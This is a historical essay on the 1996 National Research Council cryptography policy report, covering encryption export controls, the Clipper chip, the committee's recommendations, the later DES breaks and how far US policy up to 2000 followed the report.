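# The 1996 National Research Council report on cryptography policy as a precedent for expert advice on dual-use technology

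## The dispute over encryption and how the 1996 study was made

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), edited by Kenneth Dam and Herbert Lin, is a report on United States policy towards encryption, the scrambling of information so that only the intended recipient can read it. The 16 members of the Committee to Study National Cryptography Policy wrote it, and they thought the title's acronym, CRISIS, was apt. The National Research Council had assembled the committee at the request of Congress. The Council was then the operating arm of the National Academies, private bodies with a congressional charter that advise the federal government on science. The committee released the report on 30 May 1996.

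Encryption is a dual-use technology because it protects bank transfers and medical records but can also hide a drug dealer's calls from a lawful wiretap. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Congress in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer* (1994) that users need to protect sensitive messages, while police and national security agencies need to monitor them. By then the government was limiting exports of strong encryption and promoting a kind that the police could unlock, and many software companies and civil libertarians opposed both policies. The National Research Council committee favoured wider use of encryption and looser export controls. By September 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government had announced that firms could export encryption of any key length to most customers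 after a technical review.

### Keys and export licences

An encryption system turns a readable message, the plaintext, into gibberish, the ciphertext. It uses an algorithm (a series of mathematical steps) and a key (a piece of information that the algorithm uses). In a simple example from the primer in the National Research Council report, the sender numbers the letters of the alphabet and adds 1 to each letter of the message. Addition is the algorithm and 1 is the key, and the recipient subtracts 1 to recover the text. In this system both parties share one secret key, which they must exchange safely beforehand. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the mid-1970s, eases that difficulty. Each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it.

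Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper knows the algorithm, since secrets tend to leak, so the protection has to come from the key. If the algorithm has no flaw, the eavesdropper must try the possible keys one by one, an attack called brute force. A key of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible values, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work, while the user's work grows at worst in proportion to *b*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The 56-bit key of DES, the Data Encryption Standard that the US government adopted in the 1970s, has 65,536 times as many. The committee thought that a key of perhaps 168 bits could make brute force infeasible forever. Strong protection therefore required little extra computation from users, and a government that wanted to keep reading foreign messages could not rely on faster computers alone.

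The US government relied in part on export controls, which require official permission before a product, software or technical data goes to foreigners. After talks with senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls on encryption had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and so protect signals intelligence, the gathering of intelligence from intercepted foreign communications. The other was to let the government see what companies were developing and have some influence over it, since they needed permission to export. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to listen in would shrink in the long run whatever they did.

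The legal instrument was the Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms and military technology. Anyone exporting a product on it needed the department's approval. The department had no deadline, could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and did not have to defend its decision in court. The Commerce Control List, the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, had more lenient rules. Officials had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for a refusal, and had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere. Courts could review their decisions.

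Key length largely determined which regime applied. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, mass-market programs that used either of two commercial ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with 40-bit keys moved to the Commerce list. Stronger products generally needed State Department licences, which were decided case by case, but products built only for banking transactions could be of any strength. American-controlled firms abroad could also usually get licences for stronger encryption for their own use, but the regulations did not mention this practice, and a vendor often could not find out in advance whether a customer qualified.

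The committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and thought the number most likely came from political bargaining. While the committee was at work, others showed that 40-bit keys could be broken. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to recover a 40-bit key in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 computer that could have tried every possible key in 15. The same machine would have needed some 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, but DES users still had reason to worry, since a determined attacker could use far more hardware. The same month, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), seven cryptographers and computer scientists, warned that readily available technology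 made brute-force attacks fast against ciphers that had been considered adequate for several years.

American law did not limit the strength of encryption sold in the United States. But as Dam argued in his *Opening Statement* (1996) at the report's release, the export rules still affected the domestic market because software companies were reluctant to develop separate products for American and foreign customers.

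### The Clipper chip

Export controls could not stop criminals inside the country from buying encrypted telephones. According to the National Research Council report, Clinton administration officials saw three options: do nothing and risk losing the ability to wiretap, support weak encryption and leave everyone exposed, or support strong encryption whose keys a third party would hold for the authorities. They chose the third, called escrowed encryption, and on 16 April 1993 the White House announced what it called "a voluntary program", as quoted in ACM (1994), a study by the computing society of that name. The program centred on the Clipper chip, a component for telephones. Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government would split a copy of that key between two escrow agents, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. With every call, the chip also sent a short data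 field containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the temporary key for that conversation. Police with a court order could read the serial number, get both halves of the chip's key from the agents, and combine them to recover the temporary key and the conversation. The chip gave strong protection against everyone else. Its cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, which allows nearly 17 million times as many possible keys as DES.

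Skipjack was secret, so outsiders had to rely on a few independent experts with clearances, who had looked for shortcuts for breaking it in limited time and found none. Private buyers were free to ignore the Clipper chip, and most did. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 units from the telephone product line that included the chip, and some models in that line did not contain it. In his preface, Dam called the initiative "an honest attempt" at the problem but said it had driven the two sides further apart.

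### The charge from Congress

Section 267 of the defence authorisation act, *Public Law 103-160* (1993), became law on 30 November 1993, seven months after the Clipper announcement. It required the Secretary of Defense to ask the National Research Council for a "comprehensive study" of how cryptographic technologies affected national security, law enforcement, American industry and the privacy of citizens, and of how export controls affected industry. The Council was also to recommend improvements in policy. Congress set aside $800,000 of defence money for the study, and the Defense and Commerce Departments, both parties to the dispute, eventually paid for the work under contracts.

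Congress required the Secretary to direct the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts signals intelligence, and other defence agencies to "cooperate fully" with the study, but other departments received only a request. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, came under this weaker provision, although law enforcement was the main reason for escrow. Its director, Louis Freeh, still contributed to the study.

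The committee interpreted its charge broadly. By September 1994 it planned to examine the strengths and weaknesses of key escrow and how the government had arrived at its policy. The members also tried to describe current policy and found that no single document, classified or unclassified, stated it in full. They deliberately left out some questions, such as whether a bigger counterterrorism budget might compensate for looser export controls, which was outside their expertise.

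### Members, hearings and review

*A Study of National Cryptography Policy* (Lin, 1993) asked for nominations to the committee a week after the law took effect. It sought senior people from computing, cryptography, intelligence, law enforcement, business and the privacy field, who as a group would reflect the range of opinion. It also asked for people who would listen to other views and could help form a consensus. The committee's eventual agreement may therefore mean less than it would have if the Council had not looked for people able to agree.

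Dam, the chair, was a law professor at the University of Chicago who had been deputy secretary of state and then a vice-president of IBM. Ann Caracristi had been deputy director of the NSA, and Benjamin Civiletti had been attorney general. Raymond Ozzie, whose company developed the office software Lotus Notes, and Colin Crook of Citicorp came from industry. Martin Hellman of Stanford had co-invented public-key cryptography. *A Study of National Cryptography Policy* (1994), the National Research Council's public announcement of the study, lists a seventeenth member, Kumar Patel of the University of California, Los Angeles, who appears in the final report only as an outside contributor.

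The Council's rules barred current federal employees and anyone with a substantial personal financial interest that the outcome might significantly affect. The preface acknowledges that several members had potential conflicts of interest, but the committee discussed these and judged that nobody had a direct and substantial stake. The financial rule did not cover institutional ties. Caracristi was still a consultant to the NSA's scientific advisory board, and Ronald Graham worked for AT&T, which sold the Clipper telephone. A committee without such ties would have known much less, and the Council tried to balance them by choosing members with ties to several sides of the argument. The balance was imperfect, since none of the 16 members worked for a civil-liberties organisation.

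Those organisations took part as witnesses. The National Research Council's *Contributors to the NRC Project on National Cryptography Policy* (1996), an appendix to the report, lists officials of the FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency and the NSA alongside the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It also lists Tim May and Eric Hughes, founders of the cypherpunks, a loose movement that wanted everyone to have strong encryption. The full committee met for 23 days to hear briefings and argue, and smaller groups of members attended about a dozen other meetings. Members and staff took public testimony in open sessions, including a crowded one at a San Francisco conference on computers and privacy in early 1995 and another in Washington that April. They also read nearly a hundred e-mails from the public. Outside reviewers examined an early draft under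 the Academies' own procedures and sent back hundreds of suggestions and criticisms.

Dam recalled that the members at first wondered whether they could talk to one another at all. He attributed their agreement to the long time they spent with the evidence and each other, and denied that they had hidden their differences. Dam was describing a committee he chaired, but the time its members spent in one room makes his account believable.

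The report came out 30 months after the law that called for it. The Defense Department took the first ten months to sign the contract, which it did on 30 September 1994. The committee first met 18 months before the report came out, and for about five months it met while security clearances were still pending. Congress had allowed roughly two years from the final clearance, and the report came out 13 months after it, about 11 months early. In August 1995, while the committee was working, the administration proposed easier export for software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that the keys were in escrow, and the committee had to consider that proposal too.

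### The secret evidence

Much of the case for the government's policy was classified, and people disagreed about how to handle this before the committee had any members. In December 1993 Lin wrote that every member would need a high-level clearance. Some people objected to using classified material at all, and he replied that Congress had set this ground rule. Two months later Lin (1994), again under the title *A Study of National Cryptography Policy*, reopened nominations and said that only some members might need clearances. He wanted to reach experts who would refuse a clearance or would not submit to the investigation. By September the plan was for a cleared subpanel to check the unclassified report against the classified record. In the end 13 of the 16 members had full clearance.

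The 13 cleared members received classified briefings, some of them on the intelligence activities of particular countries. They agreed that the secret details, though important for particular decisions, were "not particularly relevant" to the larger questions. As Dam and Lin explain, an official setting tomorrow's policy towards a given country needs to know what that country is doing, but somebody working out the general direction of policy needs to know only that there will always be friendly and unfriendly countries. Congress had provided for classified annexes if necessary, but the committee wrote none. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, a magazine article about the report, quotes the resulting position that the "broad outlines" of policy can be analysed "on an unclassified basis".

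This also answered a familiar defence of secret policy, that critics would agree with officials if they knew what officials knew. The committee pointed out that, whether or not this claim is true, officials who make it are asking for trust from the people least inclined to trust them. The members therefore tried to stand in for these people by asking the questions that outsiders would have asked had they been in the room. The agencies assured the committee that it had received all the relevant information, so the committee argued that no agency could now plausibly say the members would have agreed with it if they had known what it knew.

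The committee acknowledged a gap in this argument, which was that it could not tell whether the agencies had withheld information. It gave two main reasons for believing that they had been open. Several members had long experience of classified work with the agencies and heard nothing that contradicted that experience. The agencies also had a strong motive to make the best case they could.

The first reason depends on how current the members' knowledge was, and Caracristi, for one, had left her post as deputy director in 1982. The second is better, because the refrain is a claim about evidence in the government's favour, which an agency would most want a sceptical committee to see. But this reason assumes that an agency will show its strongest evidence to win an argument. The preface quotes Bobby Inman, who wrote in 1982, when he was deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, that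 the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself. An agency that shared his view might rather lose the argument than reveal that evidence. The committee offered to respond in a classified setting to criticisms that involved secret material. Officials could therefore contest its conclusion, but readers without a clearance had to trust the 13 members who had heard the briefings.

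## What the committee recommended, and the objections from both sides

The government's case for export controls started from the fact that American law did not restrict domestic encryption. That left export controls as the NSA's only effective means of limiting the strength of encryption abroad, according to Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996), an essay by two trade lawyers. Security officials wanted to keep strong encryption on the Munitions List because the law behind it let them judge every export on national security grounds, whatever the destination or customer, and keep their reasons secret. Supporters also thought the controls worked, since foreign businesses made little use of encryption and much of the world's intercepted traffic was in plain text. Escrowed encryption would let companies and citizens protect themselves while still allowing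 the police to wiretap.

Software companies replied that the controls mostly took business from Americans. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products in the United States and abroad by March 1996, and Reason magazine said the controls could cost $60 billion in lost sales by the end of the decade. The companies also worried about escrow. Altman and McGlone asked whether a French company would accept software if an American body could get the keys, or an American company if the French government could get them. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed government control of encryption altogether.

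Some opponents wanted to abolish export controls, but most proposals did not go that far. Three bills in Congress in 1996 would have moved jurisdiction over commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and made generally available products easier to export. Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996), a trade-press report, judged that the bills would "largely eliminate" government control.

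The committee wanted national policy to support the broad use of encryption, with export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". It also thought both camps had oversimplified the dispute by framing it as privacy against security. Encryption that keeps a company's trade secrets from a thief prevents a crime that the police would otherwise have to solve, and encryption that keeps intruders out of the banking system protects national security.

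### Why controls could only buy time

The committee expected strong encryption to spread eventually, whatever the United States did. A government can delay the sale of products, but the underlying mathematics was public and people could take that knowledge abroad. Controls could therefore delay the loss of signals intelligence but not prevent it, and the delay would give the agencies time to adapt.

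Strict controls also risked driving foreign customers away from American software. These customers accepted its weak encryption because they liked its other features, but according to Dam and Lin, those with serious secrets might switch to non-American suppliers. The United States would then lose sales and find it harder to learn what encryption the world was using. American firms might even buy foreign products that had been weakened by arrangement with another government. The committee concluded that Washington might have only a short time to influence how encryption spread.

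Much of this was a forecast, because foreign competition had barely begun. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, since American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales. It also doubted that the long list of foreign products meant much. Trusted Information Systems had physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it held brochures. When the committee read some of the brochures and manuals, it found elementary mistakes, such as a British product accepting a key of a single character.

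The evidence from supporters of export controls was no better. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where no law restricted it, so export controls could not fully explain its rarity abroad. The major powers also designed their own ciphers, which American controls could not restrict. By the end of 1996, Altman and McGlone could cite early signs of competition, including a British group that advertised 128-bit encryption in its server software and a Japanese telephone company that planned to export chips for triple-DES, which applies DES three times with different keys.

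The committee saw relaxing export controls as insurance against losing a lead in software that might be hard to recover, while signals intelligence would probably decline anyway. This argument is weakest on timing, because a prediction about "the long run" does not establish whether that decline was two years away or ten. An agency that could keep reading foreign messages for another ten years would highly value a delay in relaxing the controls.

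### Six recommendations

Under Recommendation 1, Americans would remain free to make, sell and use any kind of encryption within the United States. The committee wanted to rule out a domestic ban, although the administration had not asked for one. It argued that a ban on encryption without escrow would be largely unenforceable. People could download unescrowed software from abroad, or encrypt a message themselves before feeding it into an escrowed device. Prosecutors might even struggle to prove that a file was encrypted, since compressed data can also look like gibberish. A ban would also raise free-speech problems.

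The committee recommended that Congress and the executive branch make policy through open debate (Recommendation 2) and bring it closer to market forces (Recommendation 3). Recommendation 3 meant letting users choose their own protection and favouring designs that outsiders could inspect. A secret cipher like the Clipper chip's could not safely be put in software, because a skilled opponent could work out the algorithm from the program.

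Government employees disliked the committee's reliance on markets. *NRC crypto breifing* (Decius, 1996), an account by two members of the online-rights group Electronic Frontiers Georgia, describes a talk that Herbert Lin gave in Atlanta that November. Many listeners, particularly those from government, were incredulous that the public should choose, and felt that market interests left out important parts of the problem. They had a point, since people buying telephones have no reason to pay extra so that the police can listen to other people's calls. The committee answered that buyers and vendors would resist a policy that ignored their needs, and that the resulting delay could leave the police and the intelligence agencies worse off than a moderate policy would.

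Recommendation 4 dealt with exports, and its first part, 4.1, would have changed the most. Products using 56-bit DES would move automatically to the Commerce Control List, as 40-bit products already did. The committee attached several conditions:

- The product had to prevent users from applying DES repeatedly to get stronger protection, which ruled out triple-DES.
- The vendor had to give the government full technical details, including source code if necessary, under a nondisclosure agreement, and help officials to understand the product.
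- Embargoes on hostile countries would stay.
- The government would raise the permitted strength periodically as technology improved.

The disclosure rule would let officials check that a product met the conditions and would spare intelligence agencies from having to work out its design. Dam and Lin argue that disclosure would not weaken a good product, because the vendor would not hand over users' keys. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby for large software companies, welcomed the 56-bit threshold but called it the "minimum level necessary" to stay competitive. Industry officials did not back the disclosure rule, according to Washington Technology, although vendors already had to meet similar requirements when they sought to move individual products to the Commerce list.

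The committee acknowledged that Recommendation 4.1 would make some of the intelligence agencies' work harder. Much of that work was picking out interesting messages from huge volumes of unencrypted text. Widespread encryption of any strength would make this sorting far harder, so moving from 40-bit to 56-bit keys would add little difficulty. But once an agency had found an important message, it would be less likely to break the encryption if the key was 56 bits long. The committee accepted this loss in return for better protection for everyone else.

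Recommendation 4.2 covered customers who needed stronger encryption than DES. Vendors could quickly export such products to companies on an approved list, which would include American-controlled firms, their regular foreign suppliers and customers, and foreign firms that officials judged to be major and trustworthy. Each company would promise to use the product only for its own business, to keep it from others, and to supply decrypted text when it received a lawful request. If necessary, it would have to prove that the text matched the encrypted original. A company that refused could lose its place on the list and face legal sanctions.

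This scheme differed from the Clipper programme because a company could hold its own keys or use no escrow at all. The administration's 1995 proposal had capped escrowed software at 64-bit keys for fear that foreigners would disable the escrow. The committee set no cap and suggested that keys of 80 or 128 bits would attract more users. The arrangement suited the police better than the intelligence agencies because companies would know that someone was reading the messages they handed over.

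Recommendation 4.3 was to make licensing faster and clearer. The State Department would approve applications unless it had a good reason to refuse, and might face a deadline. In the committee's example, a licence that the NSA had approved would take effect automatically if the State Department did not deny it within 14 days. Officials would also brief vendors each year and resolve inconsistencies in the rules. For instance, a foreign student at an American university could freely study encryption source code, but a company broke the law if it hired a foreigner to write such code.

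### Escrow and the police

Recommendation 5 was a set of measures to help the police and intelligence agencies adjust. The most disputed part, 5.3, was that the government should try escrowed encryption for its own communications, and discuss it with other countries, but stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else. The committee gave four reasons:

1. Nobody had run an escrow system on a large scale, least of all across borders.
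2. Users could easily get round escrow, and the criminals with most to hide had the strongest motive to do so.
3. Information technology was changing fast, and imposing one solution could stifle new products to meet a need that might never arise.
4. Nobody knew how the market would respond, or what form of escrow it would prefer. The committee considered this the most important reason.

The committee also distinguished between escrow for stored files and escrow for live conversations. A business that loses the key to its stored files loses the files, so it has good reason to keep a spare, which the police could then obtain with a warrant or subpoena. Callers have no such reason, because a telephone call leaves them nothing to recover. Users would probably never adopt escrow for live conversations on a large scale by choice, although the police cared most about preserving wiretaps.

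Lin told his Atlanta audience that the FBI could not give one example of a wiretap that encryption had defeated. This gave only modest support to the committee's preference for waiting, because few criminals could have owned an encrypted telephone in 1996. People who opposed escrow in principle wanted more than a delay. Rocke Verser, who led the volunteer code-breaking project DESCHALL, said in a 1997 press release that key recovery had "no place in a free society". The committee left open the possibility of pushing harder for escrow later, if encryption caused the police serious trouble and the government's own escrow trials went well.

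In the meantime, the report offered the police other help. Recommendation 5.1 was to encourage uses of cryptography that do not hide messages, such as digital signatures, which prove who sent a document. Recommendation 5.2 was for the government to promote encrypting the radio link between a mobile phone and the ground station. This would stop eavesdroppers with radio receivers, but the telephone company would still have the unencrypted call, so the police could tap it there with a court order. Better-protected networks would also reduce demand for devices that encrypt a call all the way from one speaker to the other. Recommendation 5.5 was to fund new technical skills, perhaps through a centre for federal, state and local police that could explain its methods in court without revealing the NSA's secrets.

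Some people who liked much of the rest of the report criticized Recommendation 5.4, which asked Congress to consider penalties for using encrypted communications with intent to commit a federal crime. The Georgia activists pointed out that once products encrypted messages by default, a criminal would face an extra charge merely for failing to turn the feature off. The committee had recognized this problem and left it to whoever drafted the law. Recommendation 6 called for the government to create some mechanism to promote information security in the private sector, since no agency had that job. The committee did not want the NSA to lead it, because the NSA focused mainly on military and intelligence threats.

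### How long DES stayed good enough

The 56-bit threshold depended on the committee's forecast that DES, which uses a 56-bit key, would probably remain "good enough" for most purposes for the next decade. The committee reasoned from a 40-bit key that a single workstation had found in about a week. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys, so the same workstation would need roughly 1,256 years to find one. The committee also assumed that computing power at a given price doubled every 18 months. After ten years the search would be about 100 times faster, but it would still take one workstation more than 12 years. Only "the most highly motivated and well-funded organizations" could therefore keep up such attacks.

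Four months before the committee published this forecast, Blaze and colleagues had based their own estimates on the hardware an attacker could buy. Ordinary computers are inefficient for code-breaking because much of their cost goes on parts that do not test keys. For $200, an attacker could buy a programmable chip that tested 30 million DES keys a second, about 1,000 times as many as a personal computer. They estimated that a small business spending $10,000 on such chips would take 556 days on average to find a DES key. A company spending $300,000 would need 19 days, or three hours with custom chips. The cryptographers called 56-bit keys "increasingly inadequate" and recommended at least 75 bits for protection at the time. For new systems they recommended at least 90 bits, which included about 14 extra bits to allow for 20 years of faster computers.

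A public test of the forecast began in January 1997, when RSA Data Security, an encryption company, began offering prizes for breaking DES-encrypted messages. Verser's volunteers won the first contest that June. In *WE FOUND IT!* (1997), Verser announced the key and the decrypted message, "Strong cryptography makes the world a safer place." The project's account, *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace*, strongly advised replacing DES-based systems with ones that used longer keys. EFF (1999), a press release from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the times of all four public breaks.

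| Break | Hardware | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997, Verser's team | About 14,000 Pentium-class computers | Donated computer time | 96 days |
| Early 1998, Distributed.Net | Tens of thousands of computers | Donated computer time | 41 days |
| July 1998, EFF | One machine with about 1,500 custom chips | About $210,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999, EFF and Distributed.Net | The same machine and nearly 100,000 computers | Existing machine and donated time | 22 hours 15 minutes |

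The count of 14,000 computers comes from Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, who told a Senate subcommittee in 1998 that the FBI did not have such resources. EFF explains in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) that it built its machine to rebut such claims. The core team had fewer than ten people, all part-time. The machine tested about 88 billion keys a second and, with some luck, found the right key after searching a quarter of the possibilities. Its designers expected an average of 4.5 days per key.

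The committee's calculation went wrong because custom chips cancelled almost the whole advantage of the 16 extra bits in a 56-bit key. One $83,000 computer had taken about a week to break a 40-bit key, and EFF's machine, which cost two and a half times as much, could break a 56-bit key in less than a week on average. The committee had thought that designing and running such a machine would generally cost far more than the hardware. But EFF spent $80,000 on design, integration and testing and $130,000 on materials, although volunteers wrote the software.

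The NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, made the same mistake at a House hearing in June 1997, when he said that a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need 7,000 years to break a message with a 64-bit key. A machine that tested 64-bit keys at the speed of EFF's would need about three years on average. Yet Michael Wiener, one of the cryptographers who issued the January 1996 warning, had already published plans for a million-dollar DES-breaking machine in 1993. Dr. Dobb's Journal (1998), a magazine for programmers, observed that predictions from as early as the late 1970s about the falling cost of such machines had proved accurate. The 1996 warning did overstate the danger from custom chips. A $300,000 machine built to EFF's design would have taken about three days per key, rather than the three hours given in the warning.

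The committee's forecast was partly right. If EFF's machine had run constantly for three years, each key would have cost about $860 to break, too much for someone looking for credit card numbers, so DES still protected a good deal of ordinary traffic. But the committee had also wanted to protect merger plans and bids, for which a rival might pay $860. Within about a year of the report, volunteers using donated computer time had broken a DES key. The Georgia activists were right when they objected in November 1996 that DES could not withstand industrial espionage.

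The committee had replied to people who already thought DES obsolete that no other cipher had such a long record of public scrutiny and that a replacement would take years. This was a good reason to prefer DES to an untested cipher, but a poor reason to exclude triple-DES, which uses the same algorithm. That exclusion makes sense only as a concession to signals intelligence. The compromise depended on a cipher that business rivals could not break but a wealthy intelligence agency perhaps could, and cheap custom chips were closing the gap between the two. The committee also suggested protecting DES keys with RSA public keys of about 1,024 bits. These, by contrast, came under practical threat only in 2026, when researchers forged unpadded signatures at that length (Schneier 2026) and Eric Lu factored an 862-bit RSA number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*).

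The rising threshold in Recommendation 4.1 could have corrected the error, but the committee supplied no formula or timetable, so the result depended on how officials applied it. If they had only kept pace with faster computers, they would have added one bit every 18 months and reached 57 or 58 bits by early 1999, and EFF's machine would have taken two to four times as long. If they had taken the public breaks as proof that the starting point was too low and moved to the 75 bits that Blaze and colleagues recommended, a break would have required about 524,000 times as much work. Companies would also have needed products that could switch to a stronger cipher, which the committee had advised designers to prepare for.

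## How far later policy followed the report

The committee's 56-bit threshold became government policy within seven months, but with a condition. On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export products with 56-bit keys after a one-time review if they committed to building and selling products with key recovery. Key recovery was the administration's new name for escrow, although someone inside the user's own organisation could now sometimes hold the keys.

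### From Gore's plan to the rules of 2000

According to BIS's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996), a press release from the Commerce Department's export bureau, each exporter had to submit a plan for introducing key recovery to receive a six-month licence, which the government would renew only if the company met agreed milestones. After two years, the government would stop allowing exports of 56-bit products without key recovery. Products with key recovery could have keys of any length.

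Gore described the plan as "broadly consistent" with the National Research Council's recommendations. It matched them on key length and on the freedom to use any encryption within the United States, but not on the key-recovery condition. Dam and Lin had written that none of the three export recommendations depended on vendors developing products suited to escrow. The committee had also wanted the threshold to rise over time, whereas the permission in Gore's plan would expire. Senator Patrick Leahy (1996) objected that the plan put "enormous pressure" on the computer industry to adopt key recovery, "whether their customers want it or not".

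On 15 November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. The State Department kept only products designed for military use. The order went further than the committee had wanted. The committee would have moved products of about DES strength but, because encryption had critical military uses, kept some control over stronger ones under the Munitions List. In a memorandum that day, Clinton cited the growing legitimate use of encryption and the economic importance of the market (Clinton 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). But the order also removed much of the Commerce list's appeal to exporters. Officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere, and the Justice Department gained a vote on encryption exports.

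The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put these changes into effect on 30 December. The rule presented the 56-bit exports as a transitional measure while companies built a worldwide key recovery system. In May 1997 the Commerce Department made a further exception, allowing keys of any length in products designed specifically for financial transactions.

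In September 1997 the FBI director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted manufacturers to build key recovery into every encryption product made in the United States or imported. Gore replied that this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed. By 1998 the commerce secretary, William Daley, was saying that the policy was right but its implementation had failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a January 2001 history of the debate.

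Gore announced a retreat on 16 September 1998, and the rule carrying it out appeared on 31 December, the day before the two-year window closed. Companies could export 56-bit products without any promise about key recovery. They could also export products with keys of at least 128 bits to banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries, and to the overseas subsidiaries of American companies. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) describes another category, "recoverable" products such as routers and firewalls, which a company's own administrators usually managed without a third party. This arrangement resembled Recommendation 4.2, which let approved companies hold their own keys.

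American companies had to wait until 31 months after the report to export 56-bit encryption without the key-recovery condition. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built a machine that could break a 56-bit key in days.

On 16 September 1999 the administration dropped the limit on key length for most customers. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government users everywhere except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also stopped requiring export licences for foreigners in the United States to work on encryption for American firms. The committee had complained about this rule. The final regulations appeared on 14 January 2000, and later that year the government made it easier to sell to the governments of the European Union and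 eight other countries.

The committee recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", and in a literal sense they were, since technical reviews, reporting duties and embargoes remained. But by 2000 most customers faced neither the DES-strength threshold nor the list of approved companies that the committee had wanted.

| Recommendation | Result by the end of 2000 | What happened |
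|---|---|---|
| 1. No domestic ban | Adopted | Domestic use stayed free, despite Freeh's request |
| 2. Open debate, with legislation where needed | Adopted with changes | Congress held hearings and considered bills, but the administration settled policy by regulation |
| 3 and 5.3. Follow the market and stop pushing escrow | Ignored, then adopted | The administration used export licences to promote key recovery until 1998 |
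| 4.1. Easy export of 56-bit products | Adopted with changes, then overtaken | Key-recovery condition until the end of 1998; any key length for most customers from 2000 |
| 4.2. Stronger products for approved companies | Adopted with changes, then overtaken | Access for chosen sectors and American subsidiaries in 1998; for most customers from 2000 |
| 4.3. Faster and clearer licensing | Adopted with changes | One-time reviews replaced many individual licences |
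| 5.4. Consider penalties for criminal use | Adopted | Congress considered several bills with such penalties and passed none |
| 5.5. New technical skills for the police | Adopted with changes | The administration backed an FBI technical centre, but nobody in Congress introduced its 1999 bill to fund the centre |

### Whether the report changed policy

Opponents of the administration began using the report at once. The day after its release, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, issued a bulletin, *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), highlighting the finding that the debate did not depend on classified information. Because the 13 members with security clearances had endorsed that finding, critics could cite it whenever officials appealed to secret evidence. *Landmark Crypto Study Released* (1996), in the online newsletter Fight-Censorship Dispatch,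 predicted that the report would deliver a "sizeable wallop" in Washington.

Dam thought the report had influenced the administration. *Crypto Policy Paper* (1997), a notice on the cypherpunks' mailing list, describes a paper in which he used that influence as an example of how private groups shape policy. He had adapted the paper from a talk he gave on 21 November 1996, according to *(U.S.) National Cryptography Policy (paper and report)* (Louis-Jacques, 1997). He was judging his own committee's work, and he spoke six days after the executive order, so the talk is not evidence that the report influenced the larger changes of 1998 to 2000.

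Better evidence comes from two memos by John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, who drew up the proposal behind Gore's October plan. The Central Intelligence Agency did not release them until 2000. In the first and longer memo, Deutch told Clinton and Gore that industry wanted to export stronger products immediately and that the National Research Council report "supports industry's position". Four days later, in *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, Deutch (1996) explained that Gore had asked for tighter licensing terms to reduce the harm to law enforcement.

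So the report had reached the top of the government, and the head of the intelligence agencies regarded it as support for the other side. But he did not cite it as a reason for relaxing the controls. He opposed doing nothing because that risked "unacceptable decontrol legislation from Congress" and would encourage foreign encryption. He opposed mandatory key recovery because he did not expect lawmakers in the United States, Germany or Japan to accept it. The report may have made a decontrol bill more likely by giving the bill's sponsors a respectable authority to cite, but he did not explain in the memo why Congress might act.

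The memo also shows that the government was divided. The Justice Department opposed the plan because it doubted that companies would keep their promises, and it wanted a law banning imports of encryption without key recovery after two years. The White House science office thought that 56-bit exports would be hard to stop once they began, and wanted to make them permanent. The key-recovery condition was a compromise between these positions.

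The plan matches the report most closely on key length. The administration's 1995 proposal had offered easier exports only for escrowed software, while Deutch proposed to treat 56-bit DES without key recovery on the same terms as existing 40-bit products. This was close to Recommendation 4.1, apart from the commitments he wanted from exporters. But officials might have chosen DES without the committee's help, because it was the government's own standard and the obvious next step up from 40 bits.

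The points on which the committee and the software industry disagreed are a better test of the report's influence. The committee wanted to keep stronger encryption on the Munitions List, while the bills in Congress would have moved all commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. Clinton moved all of it to Commerce, and Deutch called the transfer "an important carrot" for industry. The government also eventually allowed companies longer keys than the committee had recommended. The 1998 policy did include two of the committee's more distinctive ideas, allowing exports to companies that could supply decrypted text themselves and creating a technical centre for the police. But software companies had proposed their own way of giving the police unencrypted data in July 1998, and the FBI had proposed the centre.

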